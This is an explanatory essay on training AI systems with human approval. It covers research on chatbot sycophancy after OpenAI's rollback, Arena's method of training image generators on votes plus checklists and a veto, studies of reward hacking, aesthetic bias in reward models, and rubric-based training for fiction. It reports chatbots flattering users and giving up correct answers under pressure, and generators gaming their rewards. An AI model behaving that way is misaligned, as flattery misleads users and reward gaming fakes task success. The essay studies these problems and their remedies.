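*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) offers evidence against the most pessimistic reading. In the study, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a pool of 30, such as how to invest or how much money to share. They said which way they were leaning, then made each decision with or without chatting to an AI first. The AI offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together when they chatted with the AI than when they didn't. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the gap to widen.

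Conlon and Schwardmann think that users extract the useful information and discount the flattery they have come to expect. The chat made people more accurate on decisions that had a correct answer. This may not carry over to quarrels, where the AI has only one side's account and few facts to add. But the effect was about the same for moral decisions as for others, so the subject alone may not explain why these results look better than those of Cheng and colleagues. Another difference is that Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic AI with no AI, while Cheng and colleagues compared it with a critical one.

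When Conlon and Schwardmann told the AI to be more sycophantic than usual, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less keen to use it again. Naveed and Fain likewise found no significant gain in ratings from making the default version more sycophantic. Approval therefore seems to level off or peak as flattery increases, so a company optimising for approval would eventually stop adding flattery. That level of flattery is still too high if the aim is accuracy, since the default version gave up far more correct answers under pressure than the objective one.

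### After the rollback

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks and to treat personality problems as a reason to stop a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models earlier, and focus much more on long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

That last remedy may work less well than it sounds. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. Those with the sycophantic version felt more understood from the start than those with the neutral one, and the feeling grew. They also kept finding the conversations more helpful. Using long-term satisfaction as the criterion would have favoured flattery, just as the thumbs ratings did.

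People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, although they spent no less time with others. The difference is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had listed the measure as exploratory. But if it is real, it is a harm that would never show up in ratings of the chatbot, however long a company waited to collect them.

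Later models still flatter users. Naveed and Fain found that, without special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with a user's stated opinion 72–80% of the time on three sets of questions where a neutral model would agree 50% of the time. It is a small model, and they didn't test it against the version withdrawn in 2025. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy in newer ones. The rollback removed an extreme case, but the ordinary level of flattery seems to have stayed. Neither study isolates the effect of OpenAI's new checks.

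### What behaviour leaves out

Behavioural data covers people who never answer surveys, which no panel of evaluators can do. It also records what they do when they have a real email to write. This matters because people's stated wishes can mislead. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI, yet the participants in Naveed and Fain's own study preferred the less truthful versions. A defender of behavioural data could argue that the survey respondents gave answers that made them look good.

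Thumbs ratings are less complete than clicks, since they come only from users who choose to press a button. An average over all users can also hide rare but serious harm. Suppose an update raises the share of thumbs-up from 70% to 72% but makes the chatbot give dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000. Even if all the users who got that advice pressed thumbs-down, the average would fall by no more than 0.01 percentage points. With 500 million users a week having one conversation each, 50,000 people a week would get dangerous advice.

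Nor does the data include anyone outside the conversation. The friend who never got an apology has no button to press.

A thumbs-down is probably more trustworthy than a thumbs-up because, as OpenAI points out, it usually means that something went wrong. A company could use it only to send conversations to a human reviewer, and leave approval out of the reward. But users also press thumbs-down on unwelcome truths, so the reviewer would need some other way to judge the answer.

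## Training image generators on human votes

Image generators are also trained on human approval, which can reward prettier pictures over more accurate ones. A voter comparing two attractive pictures may not notice that one leaves out half of what the prompt asked for.

Arena is a website that shows visitors the work of two unnamed AI models side by side and asks which is better. It turns the votes into a public leaderboard with Elo scores. In October 2026, its researchers published *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for training image generators on those votes.

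### Five million votes as the only reward

The votes date from April 2025 to June 2026 and cover more than 100 generators. After removing careless voters and poor prompts, the researchers had about 5 million pairs left. They used these to train a Bradley–Terry reward model, which scores a picture for a given prompt.

An image generator starts with random noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture is left. Each round of training then works as follows:

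1. The generator makes 24 pictures for each of 48 prompts.
2. The reward model scores all 1,152 pictures.
3. A program compares each picture's score with the average for its prompt.
4. Training moves the generator towards the pictures that scored above average and away from those that scored below.

Ban and colleagues first tried this on FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter generator, using the reward model alone. The reward model's score kept rising, but the pictures soon stopped improving and then got worse, much as Gao and colleagues had found with language models. The team had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash judge quality by comparing each picture with one from the original generator. Even at the best of five points during training, the trained generator won only 50.7% of these comparisons. Its win rate on faithfulness to the prompt fell below half and kept falling.

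Ban and colleagues blame the use of a single score, in which a gain in one quality can hide a loss in another. If a dramatic sky earns 2 points from voters and a missing bicycle loses 1, a generator that adds the sky and leaves out the bicycle still gains a point overall.

### Checklists and a gate

The remedy was to add a checklist for each prompt. A language model splits the prompt into yes-or-no questions, 18 on average, and a model judge answers them for every picture. One prompt is for a colouring page with a mandala of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys. Its checklist covers whether there are skulls, whether they are tiny and whether they are part of the mandala. If there are no skulls, the other two questions count as failed. The faithfulness reward is the share of questions that the picture passes.

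Combining the votes with the checklist worked much better than using either alone, but the generator began to overdo the requested content. One prompt specified that children's toys should appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table, perhaps because a solid toy is easier for the judge to recognise.

A second checklist therefore penalises additions. It suits a prompt such as "top down pixel trader space ship with no background". But "cat in red moccasins" leaves almost everything open, so a garden behind the cat is not a fault. When the researchers applied the second checklist to every prompt, the generator removed harmless detail and left some backgrounds plain white.

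So before training, they had a language model label each of the 10,000 prompts as strict, neutral or open, and the second checklist counts only for the 3,140 strict ones. Two of the researchers labelled 400 other prompts by hand and agreed with the model on whether a prompt was strict in 89.5% of cases.

The rewards have different scales, so the program converts each one to

z = (score − average of the batch) / standard deviation of the batch

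and adds them up:

total = z(votes) + z(faithfulness) + g · z(additions)

where g is 1 for a strict prompt and 0 otherwise. The table shows how often each version of FLUX.2-dev beat the original, according to two model judges. It includes the results of a veto, which the researchers added next.

| Rewards used in training | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
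| Faithfulness only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Votes and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| The same, plus additions for every prompt | 60.5% | 55.6% |
| The same, plus additions for strict prompts | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, plus a veto on known flaws | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two generators | 66.0% | 57.2% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points and comes from one training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. GPT-5.4's judgments showed little benefit from the gate here. The evidence for the gate is stronger with PickScore, an older public reward model trained on other people's choices between generated pictures. When PickScore replaced Arena's reward model, the gate raised the win rate from 52% to 58% with one judge and from 50% to 61% with the other.

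### A veto on known flaws

The researchers then examined 205 failures of the generator with the gate and found two recurring flaws. The generator added unrequested, garbled text, and it tended towards photorealism even when the prompt named another style, such as that of Elsa Beskow's storybook illustrations.

Each flaw has its own detector. A model judge can spot garbled writing in a single picture. Excessive realism is harder to judge in isolation, so its detector compares the picture with one the original generator made for the same prompt. This detector applies only if the prompt asks for something other than a photograph.

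When a detector finds a flaw, the veto cancels whatever the picture gained from the votes:

new z = z − v · max(z, 0)

Here v is 1 if a detector that applies to the prompt has found its flaw, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the prompt asks for a watercolour of a café table, and one picture is lovely but has gibberish on the napkin. Its z from the votes is 1.5, so the veto reduces it to 1.5 − 1 × 1.5 = 0. With a faithfulness score of 0.3, its total falls from 1.8 to 0.3. A plainer picture with a blank napkin, scoring 0.6 from the votes and 0.3 for faithfulness, totals 0.9 and now ranks higher. An ugly picture with gibberish and a z of −0.8 keeps the same score, because max(z, 0) is 0 and there is no gain to cancel.

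A more obvious design would reward pictures separately for passing the detector. If a fifth of the pictures in a batch contain gibberish, a clean picture gets 0.5 on the common scale for passing and a flawed one gets −2. The table compares the two designs, leaving out faithfulness.

| Picture | z from votes | With the veto | With a separate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovely, gibberish | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
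| Pleasant, clean | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Dull, clean | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Ugly, gibberish | −0.8 | −0.8 | −2.8 |

The separate reward adds 2.5 points to any picture that passes the detector, however poor the picture is. This strongly rewards the generator for satisfying the detector by any means, such as blurring all lettering or leaving out a shop sign that the user wanted. With the veto, a picture that avoids the flaw only keeps the score it already has, so a dull picture gains nothing by avoiding it. In the experiment, the win rate with Gemini as the judge was 52.6% for the separate reward and 63.5% for the veto.

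The veto doesn't always work, however, because z is zero at the average of the whole batch, which covers 48 prompts. If every picture for a plain prompt scores below that average, the veto has nothing to cancel, and a picture with gibberish may still score highest in its group.

The veto also did not raise the overall win rate above that of the generator trained without it. The two generators had 204 and 234 clear losses, but only 92 were on the same prompts. The researchers therefore averaged the changes that training had made to the two generators, and the result had the highest score in the earlier table.

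### Sixty votes in a hundred

For the final test, Arena put the trained generators on its leaderboard, where visitors compared pictures from these and other generators without knowing which generator had made each one.

| Generator | Original score | After training | Gain | Expected win rate over the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1132.8 ± 14 | 1202 ± 13 | 69 ± 19 | 60% (57–62%) |
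| Ideogram-4 | 1204 ± 4 | 1224 ± 13 | 20 ± 14 | 53% (51–55%) |

The uncertainty of each gain is calculated by assuming that the errors in the two scores are independent. By the Elo formula, a lead of 69 points means that voters would still prefer the original FLUX.2-dev about 40% of the time. Ideogram-4's gain is only slightly larger than its uncertainty, but it put the generator ahead of every other open one. The best closed generator, Google's Nano Banana 2, scored 1261.

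Most of the improvement came from the votes, the checklists and the gate. FLUX.2-dev reached 1190 without the veto or the averaging, and the 12 points gained by adding them are within the margin of error. Ban and colleagues trained Ideogram-4 without the veto because they saw no clear sign of reward hacking. They added a reward for spelling requested text correctly because training had damaged that ability.

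Votes on Arena supplied both the training signal and the test, and the training prompts came from Arena's users too. New votes on new pictures are a better test than scoring the pictures with the reward model again, because they can expose a generator that has only learned to fool that model. But if Arena's visitors overlook missing objects or like glossy pictures more than other people do, a generator that learns to suit them will rank higher on the leaderboard. Some evidence comes from outside Arena, since the generator also won 60% of comparisons on 791 prompts from another benchmark, and the method worked with PickScore, whose training data came from elsewhere. A model judged the results in both cases, however, so nobody has yet shown that people who don't vote on Arena prefer them.

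More votes helped. The version with the gate won 53.7% of comparisons when the reward model was trained on 10,000 pairs, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000, and 64.2% with all of them.

### Different rewards, different flaws

In January 2026, Hong, Kao and colleagues at UCLA published *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, for which they trained a generator called Janus-Pro on one reward at a time to see what each would encourage. With Arena's reward model, the flaws were garbled writing and unwanted realism.

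- The Human Preference Score (HPS), a reward model trained on people's choices, led to striking backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and the pictures matched their prompts less well.
- An object detector, which checks whether the requested things are present, led to plain scenes with the object in the middle. So did a model trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.
- Every reward allowed structural errors such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

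The structural errors seem to arise because the rewards barely reflect them. The team collected about 200 pairs of pictures in which only one picture had such an error. HPS scored the error-free picture higher in 53% of pairs, hardly better than chance, and a popular aesthetic score did so in only 42%.

Training on HPS and the object detector together made the scores steadier, but the colours stayed oversaturated and the structural errors remained. The team then added a detector for the errors themselves, made by refining the instructions of a model judge on about 200 labelled pictures. GPT-4o scored the results for realism and beauty:

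| Reward | Realism | Realism with error detector | Beauty | Beauty with error detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.36 | – | 0.38 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Object detector | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Both | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Adding the object detector to HPS raised realism by 0.03, while adding the error detector raised it by 0.12. A reward aimed at a specific flaw improved realism far more than a second general reward did, but it somewhat reduced beauty.

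Even when trained on HPS alone, the small version of Janus-Pro scored higher on realism than the original, which a simple account of reward hacking would not predict. In the version with seven times as many parameters, the same training lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47. Arena's results are similar. Training on votes alone left FLUX.2-dev about level with its original, but the stronger Ideogram-4 won only 27% of comparisons with its original. A flawed reward may still help a weak generator but be of little help to a strong one, though four generators are too few to be sure.

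*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why adding up rewards doesn't prevent hacking. Some training methods push every picture towards the same high score, but the highest score a good picture can reach depends on the prompt. A white mug on a white table may never score as highly as a mountain at sunset, so a generator that has to match the sunset's score will add whatever raises the mug's score. Arena's method avoids part of this problem by comparing pictures only with others for the same prompt.

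Raising one reward can also lower others. When Ba and colleagues trained a generator only on CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, the CLIP score rose by 7% in 400 steps, while two measures of human preference fell by 3% and 4%. Their own method sets a separate target for each prompt, taken from the best combinations of scores the generator has already achieved for that prompt. People preferred the resulting pictures in nearly 80% of comparisons with other methods, but only 17% of the pictures beat the original generator's on all four rewards at once.

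Another approach is to remove a bias instead of balancing it against others. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* that the second version of HPS gives higher scores to reddish pictures, PickScore to purple ones, and ImageReward, a third reward model, to overexposed ones. Mixing the three would only replace one bias with another. Shen and colleagues instead score the same picture twice with one reward model, once with a phrase for what they want added to the prompt and once with a phrase for what they don't want. The reward is the first score minus the second, so if a reddish tint adds 2 points to both, it cancels out.

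Ten trained annotators then rated the pictures. They rated 29.4% of them excellent overall, compared with 5.3% for the original generator, although the average HPS score was the same. A rival method raised the HPS score, but only 3.7% of its pictures were rated excellent. The first method had an advantage because it targeted realism, which was part of what the annotators judged, but the HPS score was still a poor guide to their ratings.

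### Whose votes count

PickScore, HPS and Arena's reward model each give a picture one score for all viewers, even though viewers often disagree. Shen and colleagues cite agreement rates between annotators of 65.7% and 59.7% for two widely used sets of comparisons.

Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on this in *HPSv3*, the third version of HPS. They had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs of pictures, and accepted other annotators only if they chose the same picture as the artists in at least 16 of 20 pairs. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each pair in the main collection. Of these pairs, the team trained only on those with a confidence level above 95%. They also took choices directly from users of the image generator Midjourney, without this filter.

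Average agreement rose to 76.5%, and the reward model became more accurate. HPSv3 predicts people's choices in PickScore's own test data better than PickScore does (72.8% against 70.5%), and its ranking of 11 generators closely matches the human ranking.

But the filter also changes what the reward model can learn. It removes pairs that split opinion evenly, and it may keep a pair with only one or two dissenters as a simple win for the majority. If one person in ten loves grainy photographs, neither case does much to train the reward model to score grain highly. Requiring annotators to agree with the artists has a similar effect, because people with unusual taste are more likely to fail the test.

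### Asking for an ugly picture

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, tested what happens when a user wants a picture that most people wouldn't like. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary picture captions to include two to four qualities that annotation guidelines describe as bad, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Each generator made one picture from each ordinary caption and one from its rewritten version.

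If a generator follows the request, the second picture should score much lower on HPSv3 when judged against the ordinary caption. The table shows results for seven of the ten generators.

| Generator | Further training | Change in score | Score of the "ugly" picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | None by a third party | −3.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux | General appeal | −1.1 | 12.8 |
| Flux Krea | One team's own taste | −4.4 | 7.7 |
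| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None by a third party | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| The same | PickScore | −2.8 | 10.7 |
| The same | Following prompts | −4.9 | 6.6 |
| Nano Banana | Not public | −9.4 | 2.7 |

Training for general appeal made the generators worse at spoiling a picture on request. A large model, whose verdicts agreed well with people's, also judged which picture in each pair better matched the rewritten caption. About 64% of the time, the picture DanceFlux made from that caption matched it no better than the ordinary picture did. The original Flux Dev and Stable Diffusion models did better, so generators can usually follow such requests before this training. Flux Krea did best in its family, perhaps because its makers aimed at their own taste instead of an average one, or because they trained it less heavily.

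Guo and colleagues then gave the reward models both pictures along with the rewritten caption. HPSv3 scored the better match higher in only 38% of pairs, compared with 57% for its predecessor, 76% for ImageReward and 85% for PickScore. CLIP and a similar model called BLIP, neither of which was trained on human preferences, reached 91% and 97%. The unattractive picture was the better match in nearly all the pairs, so a model that simply scored unattractive pictures higher would also have done well. HPSv3's result is still striking, but PickScore did about as well as GPT-5, which doesn't fit the paper's broad conclusion that reward models perform very poorly.

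The results were similar for emotions. The team edited pictures of happy people to make them look angry, afraid or sad, and tried to leave everything else unchanged. When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the angry picture above the happy one only 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP. HPSv3's figures for fear and sadness were 32% and 44%.

The best-known number in the paper is HPSv3's score of 5.23 for Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. AI pictures that rank as highly aesthetic get between 10 and 15, while about 10,000 other paintings average 5.86. These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because HPSv3 learned from pairs of pictures for the same prompt. That training doesn't fully prepare it to compare *The Scream* with an AI picture of something else, and Ba and colleagues found that the scores pictures can reach vary between prompts.

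Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by using real photographs. They collected 2,928 with deliberate blur, grain or similar effects, and generated a clean picture of each subject. They then scored both pictures against a prompt that asked for the effect, and HPSv3 still rated the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average.

### The argument from value capture

Guo and colleagues accept that an average preference exists as a statistic, but they object to enforcing it on someone who has asked for something else. A person who wants a bleak, blurred picture for a piece about war but keeps getting polished ones may settle for one of those. The researchers call this "reversed alignment" because the user adapts to the model.

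Guo and colleagues also draw on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, which happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version, usually a number, and the number comes to dominate their decisions. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes two friends on a long holiday in Europe who refused to go to the opera because it wouldn't add enough steps to their Fitbits. Nguyen thinks people are vulnerable to this because a clear number is easy to reason with and to defend to others. Guo and colleagues consider a reward score for beauty a classic case, in which the aim changes from making beautiful pictures to making pictures with high scores, and users lose some of their say over what counts as beautiful.

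The comparison fits some people better than others. Only developers or users can be captured, since a generator has no rich values to lose. Nguyen doesn't count it as capture when people keep a proxy "under full reflective control", choosing, monitoring and adapting it in the light of their fuller values. Ban and colleagues seem to meet that condition, since they looked through the failures of their reward and changed it. A team that trains on HPSv3 because it tops a benchmark, and reports a higher HPSv3 score as its result, is closer to the friends with the Fitbits. Users would be captured if they came to see blur as a mistake because the software kept removing it. This may happen, but Guo and colleagues tested models, so their experiments can't show whether anyone's taste has changed.

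### A default that users can override

Most people who type "a dog on a beach" don't specify the lighting, so the generator has to choose it. A default that most users like saves them effort. Guo and colleagues agree that a system may reasonably follow general taste until someone asks for something different. They also discuss the objection that their unattractive pictures are just technically bad. They reply that only lack of clarity could count as a technical flaw, and that photographers often blur pictures on purpose.

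Much therefore depends on whether instructions can override the default, and in Nano Banana they can. Its pictures lost 9.4 points when the prompt asked for unattractive qualities, by far the largest drop. Nano Banana also makes conventionally attractive pictures, so the conflict between general appeal and following instructions comes from particular training methods, which developers could change. This weakens the case against having a default at all, but it supports the complaint about generators like DanceFlux.

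Arena's checklists are one way to make instructions count for more, and its second detector helps stop images in a requested style from turning into photographs. But a request for blur may be only one of 18 questions on the checklist. A generator that ignores it loses less than 6% of the faithfulness score, and may gain more than that from voters who like sharp pictures. The checklist would better protect users with unusual requests if it gave extra weight to anything that goes against common taste.

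### Fitting the reward to one person

Developers could also replace the shared score with one for each user. For *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 generated pictures from some 200 people, about 15 of whom rated each picture. Their reward model, PAMELA, takes in the picture, the prompt, facts about the user such as age, and a list of numbers learned from that user's ratings. A new user first rates 15 pictures. The program then finds the five earlier users with the most similar taste and blends their numbers to make the new user's list, much as the photograph gallery borrowed from earlier users.

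For new users, PAMELA predicted which of two pictures a person had rated higher 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3. The gain is small because most of the pairs don't divide people much. A harder test used only pairs on which two users had disagreed. Any shared score gets exactly half of these right, since it must be wrong about one of the two users. PAMELA got 61.4% right for users it had learned from and 55.2% for new ones, so it captures some personal taste but misses most of it. Part of the shortfall comes from near-ties, since accuracy on the general test rose to almost 80% when the team left out pairs with similar ratings.

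Maerten and colleagues then used PAMELA to improve pictures for six of the users. A language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, a generator turned them into pictures, and the best-scoring prompt became the starting point for the next round, up to five times. The users compared the results without knowing how each picture was made.

| Pictures optimised for | Elo score | Expected win rate over the original |
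|---|---|---|
| The user's own taste | 1065 | 57% |
| Another user's taste | 1038 | 53% |
| Nothing (original picture) | 1016 | – |
| HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |

When the program optimised a picture for somebody else, users' ratings still showed 22 of the 49 points gained over the original. PAMELA is therefore partly a better model of what these people had in common, and personalisation adds the other 27 points, equivalent to a win rate of about 54%. Newcomers would probably gain less, since the six users had helped to train the model.

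Optimising pictures for HPSv3 made them worse. Ma and colleagues had found that people preferred pictures chosen with HPSv3 to those chosen with older reward models, but the older models' pictures may have been even worse. Maerten and colleagues describe the HPSv3 results as oversaturated, with a generic "AI look". When they optimised pictures for different age groups, the pictures for younger users came out more saturated. According to Guo and colleagues, 89% of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40, so some of that look may reflect their age. However, the age differences come from PAMELA's predictions, which nobody has checked with people of different ages.

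A personal reward can also be a set of written criteria. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) describes a model that takes a few of a user's past choices, writes down likely reasons for them, and derives a short list of criteria for judging new pictures. The researchers tested it on 75 records of people's rankings, each covering 5 to 15 sets of four pictures. Shared reward models did no better than about chance on these rankings, which isn't surprising because the researchers had removed any sets that seemed unlikely to divide people. They report that their own model did better than existing methods.

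The written criteria have an advantage over PAMELA's numbers because users can read them and correct mistakes. For example, the model might conclude that a user likes warm light when the user chose the warmly lit pictures for their empty streets.

Neither kind of personal reward specifies how to handle a request that goes against a person's usual taste. Someone who has always chosen bright, cheerful pictures may need a bleak one for a funeral notice, and a reward fitted to past choices would give it a lower score. Such a reward would still need a checklist, or some other way of putting the request first.

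## Short fiction: expert readers, general readers and written rubrics

When they compared the same kinds of short fiction passage, readers with and without training in writing tended to have opposite preferences, so anyone who wants a model to write better stories has to choose whose judgment to use. A developer can also write the criteria down as a rubric and have a model apply it, but the results then depend on who wrote the rubric and how the model interprets it.

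### Two groups of readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) held a contest between 28 writers and 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Nearly all the writers had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts, the highest American degree in creative writing. Writers and models got the same detailed brief, to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie.

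The 28 writers also served as the expert readers, but never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college-educated people recruited online. Both groups saw pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. They said which was closer to the author's style and which was better written, giving 10,920 judgements in all.

The researchers first gave the models a prompt with instructions and a few samples of the author's writing. For 30 of the authors, the researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on each author's complete works.

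To measure how far readers agreed with each other, they used a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two readers who chose by tossing coins would agree on half of the pairs on average. If two readers agree on 70% of the pairs, κ is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

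| Passages and question | Experts choosing the AI | Experts' κ | General readers choosing the AI | General readers' κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, style | 29% | 0.58 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Prompted, quality | 27% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned, style | 74% | 0.54 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 58% | 0.67 | 70% | 0.12 |

The paper mostly reports odds ratios, which look more dramatic than win rates. The experts' odds ratio of 8.16 for the style of the fine-tuned passages means the AI's passage won 74% of the time, because the ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI's passage (74 to 26) by the odds of choosing the person's (26 to 74). The table's percentages for prompted passages come from the same conversion.

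When the AI was only prompted, the experts clearly preferred the human writers' prose, while the general readers slightly preferred the AI's. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's prose, the general readers by a wider margin. Chakrabarty and colleagues write that agreement among the experts increased after fine-tuning, but it increased only on quality and fell slightly on style.

General readers hardly agreed with each other, so one person's choice between two passages barely predicts the next person's. Their average preference is still clear over thousands of judgements. A reward model trained on their judgements of the prompted passages would probably favour the kind of prose that the experts disliked.

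The experts seem to have been put off partly by machine-made style. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, the experts liked a passage less the more machine-like its detector score, whereas the general readers hardly minded. But measurable features of style, mainly the density of clichés, explained only about 16% of this link, so most of what put the experts off remains unidentified.

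The contest suited the fine-tuned model. It had trained on everything the author had published, and the writers had to work in someone else's voice, which they don't usually do. A 450-word passage is also too short to test whether a plot holds together. Still, nobody had to define good writing for the model, and fine-tuning it and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) appears to describe the same experiment, with 131 general readers, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation. Here the experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases when the AI was prompted, and the AI's writing in 62% after it was fine-tuned. The paper adds the readers' reasons for their choices. General readers mostly praised flow, organisation and clarity, often saying that a passage was easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative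 voice, the characters' inner lives and how imagery and syntax served the meaning.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon also told 21 of the writers that they had preferred AI passages, then interviewed them. Many said they no longer trusted themselves to tell good AI writing from human writing. Some began to question their criteria, and some began to value writing more for the process and intention behind it.

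### Hume's true judges

The philosopher David Hume would have sided with the experts. In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), he accepted that beauty is a feeling in the reader rather than a property of the poem, but denied that everyone's feelings are equally good guides. He took the standard of taste to be the joint verdict of "true judges", who have good sense and fine perception, are practised at judging, have compared many works, and are free of prejudice.

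Hume illustrated fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One finds it good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other notices a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom.

Clichés fit this account. Someone who has read few stories can't tell that a phrase is worn out, so practice and comparison let a reader notice something that is really there. The AI detector is like the key, because it picked up a difference between the passages independently of the experts. But the key shows only that the wine tasted of leather, not that leather spoils wine. Likewise, the detector can't show that the general readers were wrong to enjoy the prompted passages.

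Experts may also agree because they learned the same convention, whether or not it makes for better stories. The 28 writers were between 25 and 35, all lived in the United States, and nearly all had trained in the same kind of writing programme. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who found that the slogan of these programmes changed from "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "Find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s, which is roughly the opposite advice.

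A kappa of 0.67 could therefore reflect either fine perception or common schooling. Asking equally well-read people from other literary traditions would help separate the two. Hume relied on lasting appeal, noting that Homer pleased readers in ancient Athens and still pleased them in eighteenth-century Paris, but a developer can't wait centuries to evaluate a training run. Hume also accepted that no standard can settle some differences in taste. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being mistaken at any age.

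When the experts judged the fine-tuned passages blind, they did not favour the human authors. Hume required critics to be free from prejudice, so by his standard these blind choices should count for more than the experts' second thoughts after they learned who had written each passage. A writer can reply that a story is partly an act of communication, so it matters who is speaking. On that view, comparing anonymous passages cannot measure success, and an optimiser that receives only text cannot pursue it.

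A convention may be good enough for training. It produces more consistent judgements than 516 unconnected tastes, and a publisher whose customers share the convention may want a model trained on it. The model's makers should then say that it writes well by the standards of American writing programmes.

### Training on a written list

Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys their use with language models and sorts them by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, an analytic one gives a mark for each of several qualities, and an atomic one consists of yes-or-no questions, like the checklists for generated images. Rubrics for stories are usually analytic, because few people would answer "Does the story evoke a genuine emotional response?" with just yes or no.

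Rubrics as Rewards is the basic way of training on a rubric. A model judge reads each story together with the whole rubric and scores the story between 0 and 1. As with the generated pictures, training then favours the stories that score above the average for their prompt.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Rubric Curriculum RL* with Qwen3-4B, a small model by current standards (4 billion parameters). The reward climbed steadily to near its maximum, but the trained model's win rate against its original version fluctuated without consistent improvement. Averaged over five training runs, the win rate levelled off early, between about 55% and 65%.

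The judge missed some problems that are visible in the stories. The trained model repeated phrases more often than the original model did. In one story, it wrote a string of stray symbols where it should have said how long a reporter called Clara Morgan had covered small-town oddities.

Motwani and colleagues blame two features of the method. The target never changes, so the policy can eventually find the judge's weaknesses. The judge also combines many qualities into one number, so the training signal doesn't show which of them earned the reward.

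They estimate how much information is lost by combining the criteria into one overall verdict. If the verdict gives equal weight to K criteria, and the stories are close enough that it could go either way, it carries roughly 1/K² as much information about any one criterion as a direct comparison on that criterion. With 13 criteria, that is 1/169.

### One new criterion at a time

Rubric Curriculum RL, the method that Motwani and colleagues propose, replaces scores with comparisons and brings in the criteria one by one:

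1. The policy writes eight stories for a prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model compares the stories in pairs, on one criterion at a time.
3. A story's score on a criterion is the share of the other stories that it beats.
4. The newest criterion gets half of the total weight, and the older ones share the other half equally.
5. After every 100 training steps, the program adds the next criterion.

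If k criteria are active, the reward is

R = ½ · (win rate on the newest) + 1/(2(k − 1)) · (sum of the win rates on the others)

For the first 100 steps there is only one criterion, and it has all the weight.

The first three criteria are whether the story follows the prompt, whether the plot is coherent and whether the characters have depth. Suppose that the third has just come in and the policy has written four stories. Each story has three opponents, so it can win 0, 1, 2 or 3 comparisons on each criterion. (The results are invented.)

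| Story | Wins on prompt (weight ¼) | Wins on plot (weight ¼) | Wins on character (weight ½) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.42 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.58 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 |

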